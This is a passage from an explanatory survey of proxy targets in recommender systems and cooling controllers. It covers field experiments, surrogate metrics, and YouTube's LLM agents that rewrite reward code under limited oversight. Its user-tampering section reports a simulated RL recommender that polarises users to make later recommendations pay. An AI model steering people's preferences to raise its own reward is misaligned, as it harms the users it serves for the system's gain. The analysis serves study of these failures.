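A recommender can also defeat an attempt to help its users, as Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a study of one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a random 10 per cent of users. The bonus ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

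The researchers analysed 100,000 users from the promoted group and 100,000 controls. A reminder reached 18.5 per cent of the promoted group and 2.3 per cent of the controls. During the campaign, the promoted group's use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75 per cent higher. Its total use was 2.18 per cent higher, or a little over two minutes a day for a typical user, who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app. Eight weeks later, night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher, but the effect on total use had faded after about six weeks.

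Luo, Yao and Zhang explain the result as forced exploration. Before the campaign, the recommender showed some users little celebrity content, so it had little evidence that they might like it. The reminders produced that evidence, the platform retrained its models on the new responses, and users' feeds became more appealing. They show that categories popular with celebrity fans gained a larger share of recommendations. Viewing of livestreams, which the short-video recommender does not select, did not increase.

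The experiment provides much stronger evidence that use increased than of what caused the increase. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations for celebrity videos rose by only 0.6 per cent of its original level, while the share for games rose by 3.9 per cent. If people who are awake at night prefer games, extra night-time viewing could have changed the mix. The researchers also report that the recommender changed most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as their theory predicts. But the differences between these users and those who had seen the most celebrity content are not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

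The company's scoring system weighted predictions of viewing time, likes and shares, and Luo, Yao and Zhang describe no planning over later sessions. A recommender without such planning can therefore produce lasting changes because engineers keep retraining it on what users did. The researchers did not measure sleep or well-being, and they leave the effect on users' welfare open. They regard the extra engagement as a sign of better matching, but better matching may make it harder for users to stop and go to bed.

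### Evidence that personalisation helps

People use recommenders because it is hard to find something worthwhile among millions of items. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues that compared personalised rankings with a single list of bestsellers. Personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, the value people get from a purchase beyond what they pay, although some people gained much more than others. Economists usually infer this value from people's choices, so their estimates can miss regret. This is probably a smaller problem for considered purchases than for videos in an endless feed.

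Feedback remains even without personalisation. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. Songs with a few early downloads moved up the list and attracted more. Different songs became hits in otherwise identical copies of the site, and quality predicted popularity poorly. Ranking by popularity had made downloads a poor measure of quality, even though the site used no learned model of individual users.

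Lerman cites meta-analyses that link heavier use of digital platforms to worse mental health, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether one causes the other. The link could also arise because unhappy people spend more time online. None of the experiments described here tracked a clinical outcome such as depression, so they cannot settle the dispute.

### Does planning ahead reward changing the user?

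Reinforcement learning itself raises a separate worry. A sequential recommender's total reward includes rewards from later recommendations, which depend on what the user will like by then. If today's recommendations can change the user's tastes, a policy can raise its total reward by making the user easier to please.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) defines user tampering by comparing the policy an algorithm learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on the user's later preferences. If the two policies choose differently in any state, the algorithm is exploiting user tampering. In the paper's simulation of political news, a learning algorithm polarised simulated users with early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more reliably.

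A small invented case shows when this pays. A moderate reader clicks on balanced articles 50 per cent of the time and on partisan ones 40 per cent. Each partisan article has a probability c of turning the reader into a committed partisan, who then clicks on partisan articles 80 per cent of the time for ever. A policy that considers only the next click shows balanced articles to the moderate reader. So does any policy in a world where articles never change readers. But a policy with discount factor γ earns more from partisan articles if

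$$c > \frac{1-\gamma}{3\gamma}$$

| Discount factor | Chance of conversion per article above which polarising pays |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.34% |
| 0.999 | 0.033% |

A policy can learn to polarise users without anyone programming it to, provided it has a reward for clicks, a long enough horizon and data that reveal how polarisation affects clicks.

These conditions are also the weakest part of the argument. At Pinterest's discount factor of 0.75, one article in nine would have to convert the reader, which is hardly believable. At 0.95 the figure is about one in 57, which is still very high for a single article. The calculation also favours polarising because it treats conversion as permanent, when real readers can change their minds again.

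Recommenders may also have little control over what people want. Friends, work, other media and events also influence people, and three months without Facebook's ranking produced no detectable change in polarisation. Even if a recommender has some influence, its algorithm has to learn about it from noisy data. Mladenov and colleagues' learning algorithm could not reliably tell chocolate from kale, even in a model with only one hidden quantity and two choices. However, seven weeks of X's algorithm changed whom people followed, so a feed can have a lasting influence on at least some of its users.

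The definition also does not separate harmful influence from helpful influence. In the chocolate-and-kale model, a far-sighted policy recommends kale because kale raises the user's satisfaction. If recommendations had no effect on the user, the same training would produce a policy that recommends chocolate. So if satisfaction is one of the user's preferences, the definition counts the kale policy as tampering too. Mladenov and colleagues regard the ability to create new interests and improve satisfaction as a main attraction of reinforcement learning for recommenders. Whether a change is acceptable depends on something the definition leaves out, such as whether the user would endorse it.

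No study described here shows a deployed recommender changing users' preferences because its later reward depended on them. Showing that preferences had changed would not be enough, since a recommender that optimises only for immediate reward can change them by accident. The definition also requires a comparison with a world in which recommendations don't influence people, which researchers can build in a simulator but not on a live service.

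### Separating the target, the content supply and planning

A harmful feed can have at least three causes. The ranker may have the wrong target, the available posts may be bad however the ranker orders them, or a sequential policy may be steering users towards states that yield more reward later. The table shows how far each study can separate these causes.

| Study | What differed between the groups or feeds | What it cannot separate |
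|---|---|---|
| Twitter audit (Milli and colleagues) | Engagement ranking or chronological order, on the same day | Lasting effects; changes in what people post |
| Facebook and Instagram (Guess and colleagues) | Usual ranking or chronological order | Effects the ranking had before the experiment |
| X feed (Gauthier and colleagues) | Algorithmic or chronological feed | The engagement target from X's other ranking choices |
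| X re-ranking (Piccardi and colleagues) | Amount of hostile content | Why the content was in the feed |
| Sleep reminder (Luo, Yao and Zhang) | A ranking bonus, followed by retraining | Retraining from the reminder's direct effect on viewers |

The evidence about the target is the strongest, because Milli and colleagues asked each person about both selections, which were drawn from the same pool of tweets. But the chronological tweets were not a neutral baseline, because Twitter's ranking had influenced whom people followed, and writers may have learned to post what it ranked highly. Milli and colleagues note that the ranking's long-term effect could therefore be larger than the difference they measured.

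None of these experiments measures how the content supply changes, because each changed the feeds of too few users to give creators a reason to adapt. A company would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language community to observe how creators respond.

Planning is the least tested of the three. YouTube's test of SlateQ had nearly the right design, because little changed except the time horizon, but the engineers reported only three weeks of engagement data. Researchers could test the preference-shifting claim directly by running the same comparison for a year and regularly asking users what they like and whether they approve of how their interests have changed.

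## Can better targets prevent these failures?

The obvious remedy for a poor proxy is to optimise something closer to the goal. For a recommender, this is usually an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as whether a user still visits after six months. Companies can't wait six months to judge every new policy, so they predict this outcome from signals that arrive within days. For a cooling plant, the remedy is often to install a meter that measures an undesirable effect the reward omits.

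### Predicting a slow result from early signals

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for a later one that matters more. Drug trials often measure blood pressure because counting heart attacks would take years. A recommender company can combine several early signals into a surrogate index. From old records it fits a function μ(s), the average long-term result for users whose early signals were s. It then runs a short A/B test and averages the predictions for the users who received policy a:

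$$\hat Y(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(S)\mid A=a\right]$$

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this estimate. The company must assign users to policies at random. The relation between signals and result must be the same in the old records as in the new test. And once the company has a user's early signals, knowing which policy the user received must not improve the prediction. The usual argument for the last assumption is that the policy affects the result only through the signals. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), for example, a price discount may affect later retention only through early signals such as how much content subscribers consume and how much they pay.

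Suppose 80 per cent of heavy first-week viewers and 50 per cent of light ones are still users after six months. Under the old policy, 40 per cent of users are heavy viewers, so 62 per cent of users stay. A new policy promotes misleading headlines and raises the share of heavy viewers to 50 per cent. The surrogate index predicts that 65 per cent will stay. But the headlines also reduce trust in the service, so only 70 per cent of heavy viewers and 45 per cent of light ones stay, or 57.5 per cent overall. Retention falls even though watch time rises, because the policy also affects retention through trust, which the company does not measure.

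A surrogate can fail even when the action affects the outcome only through it. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives an invented example of a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats. The table converts the example's probabilities into numbers for 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Heartbeat regular, without drug → with drug | Survivors, without drug → with drug |
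|---|---|---|
| 300 who need a regular heartbeat to survive | 294 → 237 | 288 → 232 |
| 700 who usually survive either way | 14 → 693 | 686 → 693 |
| All 1,000 | 308 → 930 | 974 → 925 |

The drug triples the number of regular heartbeats but kills 49 more people. It makes heartbeats more regular in patients who hardly benefit from the change and less regular in patients who depend on a steady rhythm. Yin and colleagues trace the problem to a hidden characteristic that affects both the surrogate and the outcome. A recommender could fail in the same way by increasing watch time among loyal users, who would have stayed anyway, while reducing it among newcomers. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes can let short-term engagement rise while long-term retention falls.

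*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out this reversal. Better surrogate values must go with better results, the action must not make low surrogate values more common, and people with the same surrogate value must do at least as well with the action as without it. Both examples break the last condition. Checking it directly requires the long-term result, which the company hoped to avoid waiting for.

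### How often short tests mislead

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. At Netflix, an analysis of 200 A/B tests found that 95 per cent would have led to the same launch decision after two weeks as after two months.

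But several of the known reversals involve changes to content quality, the kind of change a company makes to repair an engagement target. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer penalties for low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4 per cent more impressions, but after two years it was less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. If the companies had relied on the early results, YouTube would have rejected its change and Facebook would have kept the worse ranking.

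The workshop's evidence is uneven. Participants suspected that published work exaggerates reversals because they make interesting papers. But companies stop clearly bad experiments early, so they have few long records of harmful changes. Two months is also too short to reveal a reversal like Facebook's.

Using a surrogate as a target can destroy the relation that made it useful. One participant described a team that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then sends users a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity rises, but for a new reason, so it no longer predicts day-60 activity. Sigerson and colleagues also note that a permanent change keeps affecting users after the test ends, so its full effect cannot pass through first-week signals.

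Workshop participants found that companies often do well with the simplest surrogate, the short-term effect on the long-term measure itself. Elaborate indices are harder to explain, and managers lose trust in a number when nobody can tell them why it changed. The participants' firmest recommendation was to run at least some long experiments, because a company has no other way to validate its surrogates.

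### Spotify's two-month forecast

Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a podcast recommender that looks about two months ahead. The old ranker chose the show that a user was most likely to try. The new one scores each unfamiliar show by

$$\text{score} = P(\text{listen}) \times (1 + D)$$

P(listen) is the chance that the user tries the show if Spotify recommends it. D is the number of days on which the user would then return to it over the next two months. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would return to it on two days. The same user has a 6 per cent chance of trying a history show and would return to it on nine days. The interview show scores 0.3 and the history show scores 0.6, so Spotify recommends the history show.

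The forecast follows one show because the effect of a single recommendation on all listening is too small to measure easily. Maystre and colleagues compare the problem to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. They estimate that their approach needs up to 120,000 times less data than a more general one. To get this saving, they assume that a recommendation does not affect listening to other shows, which they admit is a simplification. They also assume that people who find a show through a recommendation return to it as often as people who find it by searching.

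In the first A/B test, each user received one recommendation on the home screen. The old ranker, the new ranker and two variants all chose the same show for about 37 per cent of users. Among the rest, people in the new ranker's group spent 81 per cent more time on the recommended show over 60 days than those in the old ranker's group, although fewer tried it. The forecasts of return visits closely matched the actual visits, which supports the assumption about how people find shows.

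The 81 per cent figure covers only time spent on the one recommended show. In a nine-week test on a whole row of recommendations, total podcast listening in week 8 rose by 1.7 per cent, and 5.4 per cent more users found at least one show they kept listening to. The gain in listening built up over several weeks, so an early measurement would have understated it. The reported measures cover only podcasts, so they do not show whether the extra listening replaced music.

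### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe how YouTube replaced a hand-designed formula for combining behaviour predictions. A small neural network takes predictions such as the chance of a click and the likely watch time, and estimates what each video would add to the user's later satisfaction. The system assumes that a user goes down the list and, at each video, clicks, leaves the page or moves on. It ranks videos by

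$$\frac{p_{click}}{p_{click}+p_{leave}}\,\big(R_{click}-R_{leave}\big)$$

R_click is the total future reward if the user clicks the video, and R_leave is the future reward if the user leaves the page. R_leave is usually above zero because someone who leaves may find another video on the homepage. Suppose R_leave is 8. Video A has a 10 per cent chance of a click, a 10 per cent chance of making the user leave, and an R_click of 12, so it scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) × (12 − 8) = 2. Video B has a 5 per cent chance of a click, a 1 per cent chance of making the user leave, and an R_click of 11. It ranks higher, with a score of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) × (11 − 8) = 2.5.

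In live tests, a simplified version raised YouTube's main satisfaction metric by 0.21 per cent over the old formula, and adding the model of leaving raised it by a further 0.66 per cent. When the team set R_leave to zero, the reward from the ranker's page rose by 0.2 per cent, but the service-wide main metric fell by 0.46 per cent. Without subtracting R_leave, the system rewarded the ranker for viewing that would have happened elsewhere on YouTube. A plant reward that omits the room fans has the same fault.

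It is harder to judge whether users were more satisfied. Wu and colleagues describe the reward as satisfaction with what users watched, but refer readers to an earlier YouTube paper for the definition. Their tests lasted roughly a week, which is short for a claim about long-term satisfaction. The YouTube change that ranked trashy videos lower took more than three weeks to show its benefit.

### Asking people instead

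Surveys are the most direct alternative to using behaviour as the target. A service can ask a small sample of users whether they were glad to have watched something, train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and use the prediction as a reward. This could distinguish viewers who enjoyed an hour of videos from those who regret it.

People who answer a satisfaction survey may differ from those who do not. Suppose 1,000 people watch each of two videos, and 500 are glad to have watched X while 700 are glad to have watched Y. For X, 4 per cent of happy viewers answer but only 1 per cent of unhappy ones do, because many unhappy viewers close the app before the question appears. The survey then records 20 good answers and 5 bad ones, or 80 per cent satisfaction. If 2 per cent of both groups answer for Y, it records 14 good and 6 bad, or 70 per cent. A policy that learns from these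 answers would favour X. It would also favour videos for which the model that predicts satisfaction gives too high an estimate.

YouTube uses survey answers. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists them among roughly 100 signals and combinations that engineers can use to approximate long-term satisfaction. Neither that paper nor the one by Wu and colleagues reports what surveys add on their own, so it is unclear how much of any live gain comes from them.

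Another approach is to learn the reward from comparisons. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, suggest showing a judge two histories of users' behaviour and asking which is better. A network then learns a reward r for each step, such that the chance of preferring history 1 to history 0 is

$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{e^{\sum r^{(1)}}}{e^{\sum r^{(0)}} + e^{\sum r^{(1)}}}$$

If the rewards in history 1 add up to 3 and those in history 0 add up to 2, the model predicts that the judge will prefer history 1 about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until its predictions match the judgements. Judges only have to compare histories, so nobody needs to decide how many seconds of viewing a like is worth.

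Although the paper's title refers to human preferences, the experiment used a program to compare 20,000 pairs of user histories from a short-video platform. The program selected the user whose sessions had become longer or whose visits had become more frequent. The resulting policies scored 21 to 55 per cent higher than the best alternative, but only in estimates from old logs. Xue and colleagues therefore showed that a network can recover an engagement rule from comparisons. Human judges might not improve the target much if they saw only these histories, because the logs do not show whether more frequent visits did the user any good.

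### Reward models at Netflix

Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe a Netflix ranker built on a large language model. The model reads a text summary of what a member has watched and scores every title in the catalogue. It learns to predict what members chose, but separate reward models decide how much each choice counts. In simplified notation, the ranking part of the training loss is

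$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i \log p(\text{title}_i \mid \text{history}_i)$$

The weight w_i is higher if the choice resembles those that usually precede good long-term outcomes, such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. Suppose 100 members have the same history, and 60 chose a familiar series while 40 chose a documentary. With equal weights, the model learns probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. If each documentary choice has a weight of 2 and each series choice a weight of 1, the weighted totals are 80 and 60, so the documentary ranks first with a probability of 57 per cent, against 43 per cent for the series.

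Some of the weights serve business aims, such as balancing films against games, so the target is not purely member satisfaction. The long-term weights also depend on how strongly a choice correlates with later outcomes. If keen members both watch documentaries and stay subscribed, the weights will favour documentaries even if watching them doesn't cause anyone to stay. Keenness is the hidden cause here, and hidden causes of this kind also bias a surrogate index.

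Netflix considered reinforcement learning but postponed it. In early experiments, such methods improved on ordinary training but took much more resources to train. Li and colleagues chose weighting because it is simpler, more stable and needs fewer resources. However, weighting only changes how much recorded choices count, so the model cannot try a new sequence of recommendations and learn from the result.

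In a four-week A/B test on about 10 per cent of Netflix's traffic, GenRec raised the company's core metric by 0.006 per cent, a statistically significant gain. The baseline was an older ranker with a different design, so the test does not show whether the reward weights contributed.

### Is retention a measure of benefit?

Most of these systems are designed to bring people back. Netflix describes its long-term objective as a proxy for satisfaction and retention, and Spotify's forecast counts the days on which someone returns to a show. A critic can object that retention is still the platform's measure. The log is the same whether a person returns every night because a service improves their life or because they find it hard to stop. This objection clearly applies to the work of Maystre and colleagues, who state that their method aims to create lasting listening habits.

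Operators argue that returning is better evidence of enjoyment than clicking. Maystre and colleagues treat returning to a show as a sign that the listener enjoys it, and they found in tests that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. Facebook's experience with clickbait also supports the operators' argument, since the content that raised activity in the first month lowered it over two years. When poor content drives people away, a company that optimises retention has a reason to remove it.

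This reply does not cover content that harms people and also keeps them coming back. In the sleep-reminder experiment on the Chinese short-video platform, night-time use was still higher eight weeks later, which would count as success under a retention target. The reply is probably stronger for a podcast that someone chooses once a week than for an endless feed that plays the next video automatically.

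A company could test the objection by asking users about their own use. Suppose two policies each keep 60 of every 100 users for six months. Under the first, 50 of those 60 say they spend about as much time on the service as they want to. Under the second, only 35 say so, and the other 25 say they would like to cut down. The second policy depends much more on use that people do not endorse. People can misjudge their own habits, so their answers would not settle the matter, but a difference like this would give the company a reason to investigate.

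### When software redesigns the reward

At YouTube, language-model agents now propose changes to the reward. In the system that Wang and colleagues describe, one agent searches user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and then rewrites the code that defines the reward. The software trains a ranker on the new reward and scores the ranker with a proxy, such as how well its predictions match which videos people watch for a long time. The software cannot compare rewards by training loss, because a ranker that only has to predict clicks will have a lower loss than one that must also predict satisfaction.

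A second agent ranks the candidates each day and sends the best to live A/B tests. It reads the results and decides which tests to continue. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

One new reward multiplied the old one by a factor that reflected whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site. It raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05 per cent and a metric for the page where it ran by 0.17 per cent. In another case, the agent took two weeks to tune four numbers in an existing reward, after engineers had tried for months without improving both metrics.

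The new reward therefore has to pass an offline proxy, a live test against the company's main metrics, and human review. The published prompt also contains guardrails, for example that a certain metric should rise by no more than 1 per cent. These instructions to a language model are a weaker safeguard than a separate program that blocks any candidate outside the limit. Human review is more independent, but the reviewers look at metrics that the agents were already trying to improve. None of these checks is designed to detect when those metrics no longer reflect what users want.

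Running many tests also produces false successes. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for engineers. If 100 changes had no effect, about two or three would still show a statistically significant gain by chance. Repeating each winning test with new users would remove most of these, but it would not catch a reward whose harm appears after several months. Wang and colleagues describe feedback that takes days or weeks.

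### Repairing an energy target

In a cooling plant, the designer can add many missing costs to the reward directly:

$$r = -\left(p_E\,E_{site} + p_W\,W + p_N\,N\right)$$

E_site is the electricity used by the whole site, including the room fans and servers; W is the water used; and N is the number of times machines start. The prices p convert these quantities to money. Moving electricity use from the chillers to the server fans can improve power usage effectiveness while total use rises, but it does not increase this reward.

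Whole-site energy is a noisier measure than narrower ones. In the Chinese data centre, a 1 per cent change in the servers' workload would have hidden the controller's saving. To reduce this noise, the operator can compare periods with the same workload, or meter the server fans separately and exclude the power used for computing. Whole-site energy is therefore often better for checking a controller over several months than for training it every five minutes.

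Adding water use to a controller's cost target requires a price for water. Suppose that, for each megawatt-hour of heat removed, evaporative cooling uses 1.5 cubic metres of water and dry cooling uses an extra 0.1 MWh of electricity. At €100 per MWh, that extra electricity costs €10. If water costs €3 per cubic metre, the water for evaporative cooling costs €4.50, so the controller chooses evaporative cooling. It switches to dry cooling only when water costs more than about €6.70 per cubic metre. A utility's price may not reflect a local drought, so an operator in a dry region may prefer a fixed limit on water use.

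A better reward does not correct a faulty sensor. Comparing two thermometers can show that one is wrong but not which, as at the Trane plant. With three, the controller can use the middle reading, which stays reasonable if any one fails. The thermometers should not share a power supply, a calibration or a position in the pipe, or one fault could affect them all. It also helps to keep one sensor out of the controller's data, because the controller cannot exploit errors in readings it never receives.

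In a data centre, operators can also check the heat removed by the water against the servers' electricity meter, because nearly all the electricity the servers use becomes heat. The heat removed is the water's flow multiplied by its temperature rise and a constant. If the water warms by 10°F, a 2°F error in one thermometer changes the calculated heat by 20 per cent, which would stand out against the meter reading. An office building lacks this check because no meter measures the heat from its windows and occupants.

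Engineers also need to correct the limits. In the Trane trials, they relaxed a limit when it blocked the learned controller from an action that the old rules had taken safely. Comparing the two in this way can only loosen limits. Engineers should also list actions that the learned controller takes and the old rules never did, and ask the building manager whether any of them is a problem. This could reveal a missing limit, such as one on humidity, that nobody had needed to write down before. The manager would have to review the list again after each change of season, because the controller will find different settings in different weather.

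### What each sector can measure

The table compares some of the quantities that the targets leave out.

| Missing from the target | Possible measurement | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used elsewhere on the site | Electricity meters | Changes in workload |
| Water | Water meter | The value of water during a shortage |
| Wear on machines | Number of starts; repair records | Damage that appears years later |
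| Occupants' comfort | More thermometers and humidity sensors; complaints | People differ, and many do not complain |
| Benefit to a recommender's users | Surveys, retention, reports of regret | Which measure should count when they disagree |

Energy and water have agreed units, and a utility with no stake in the controller's success often reads the meter. Comfort is a partial exception, because engineers can agree on a room's temperature even if two people in the room disagree about whether it is comfortable.

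Recommender systems have no measure of user welfare comparable to an energy bill. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that recommenders lack a clear way to tell whether users are satisfied. If a policy raises retention by 1 per cent and lowers survey satisfaction by 1 per cent, someone has to decide how much each measure matters before judging whether the policy is an improvement. At present, the company usually makes that decision.

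The company can still make its mistakes easier to find by keeping one measure out of training. For example, it could ask a random sample of users every few months whether they are glad of the time they spend on the service, and use the answers only to judge policies. If retention rose while these answers worsened, the company would know that its target no longer matched users' judgement. The measure would gradually lose its independence if engineers kept launching whichever policy scored best on it, so the company would need to use it sparingly or change the questions occasionally.
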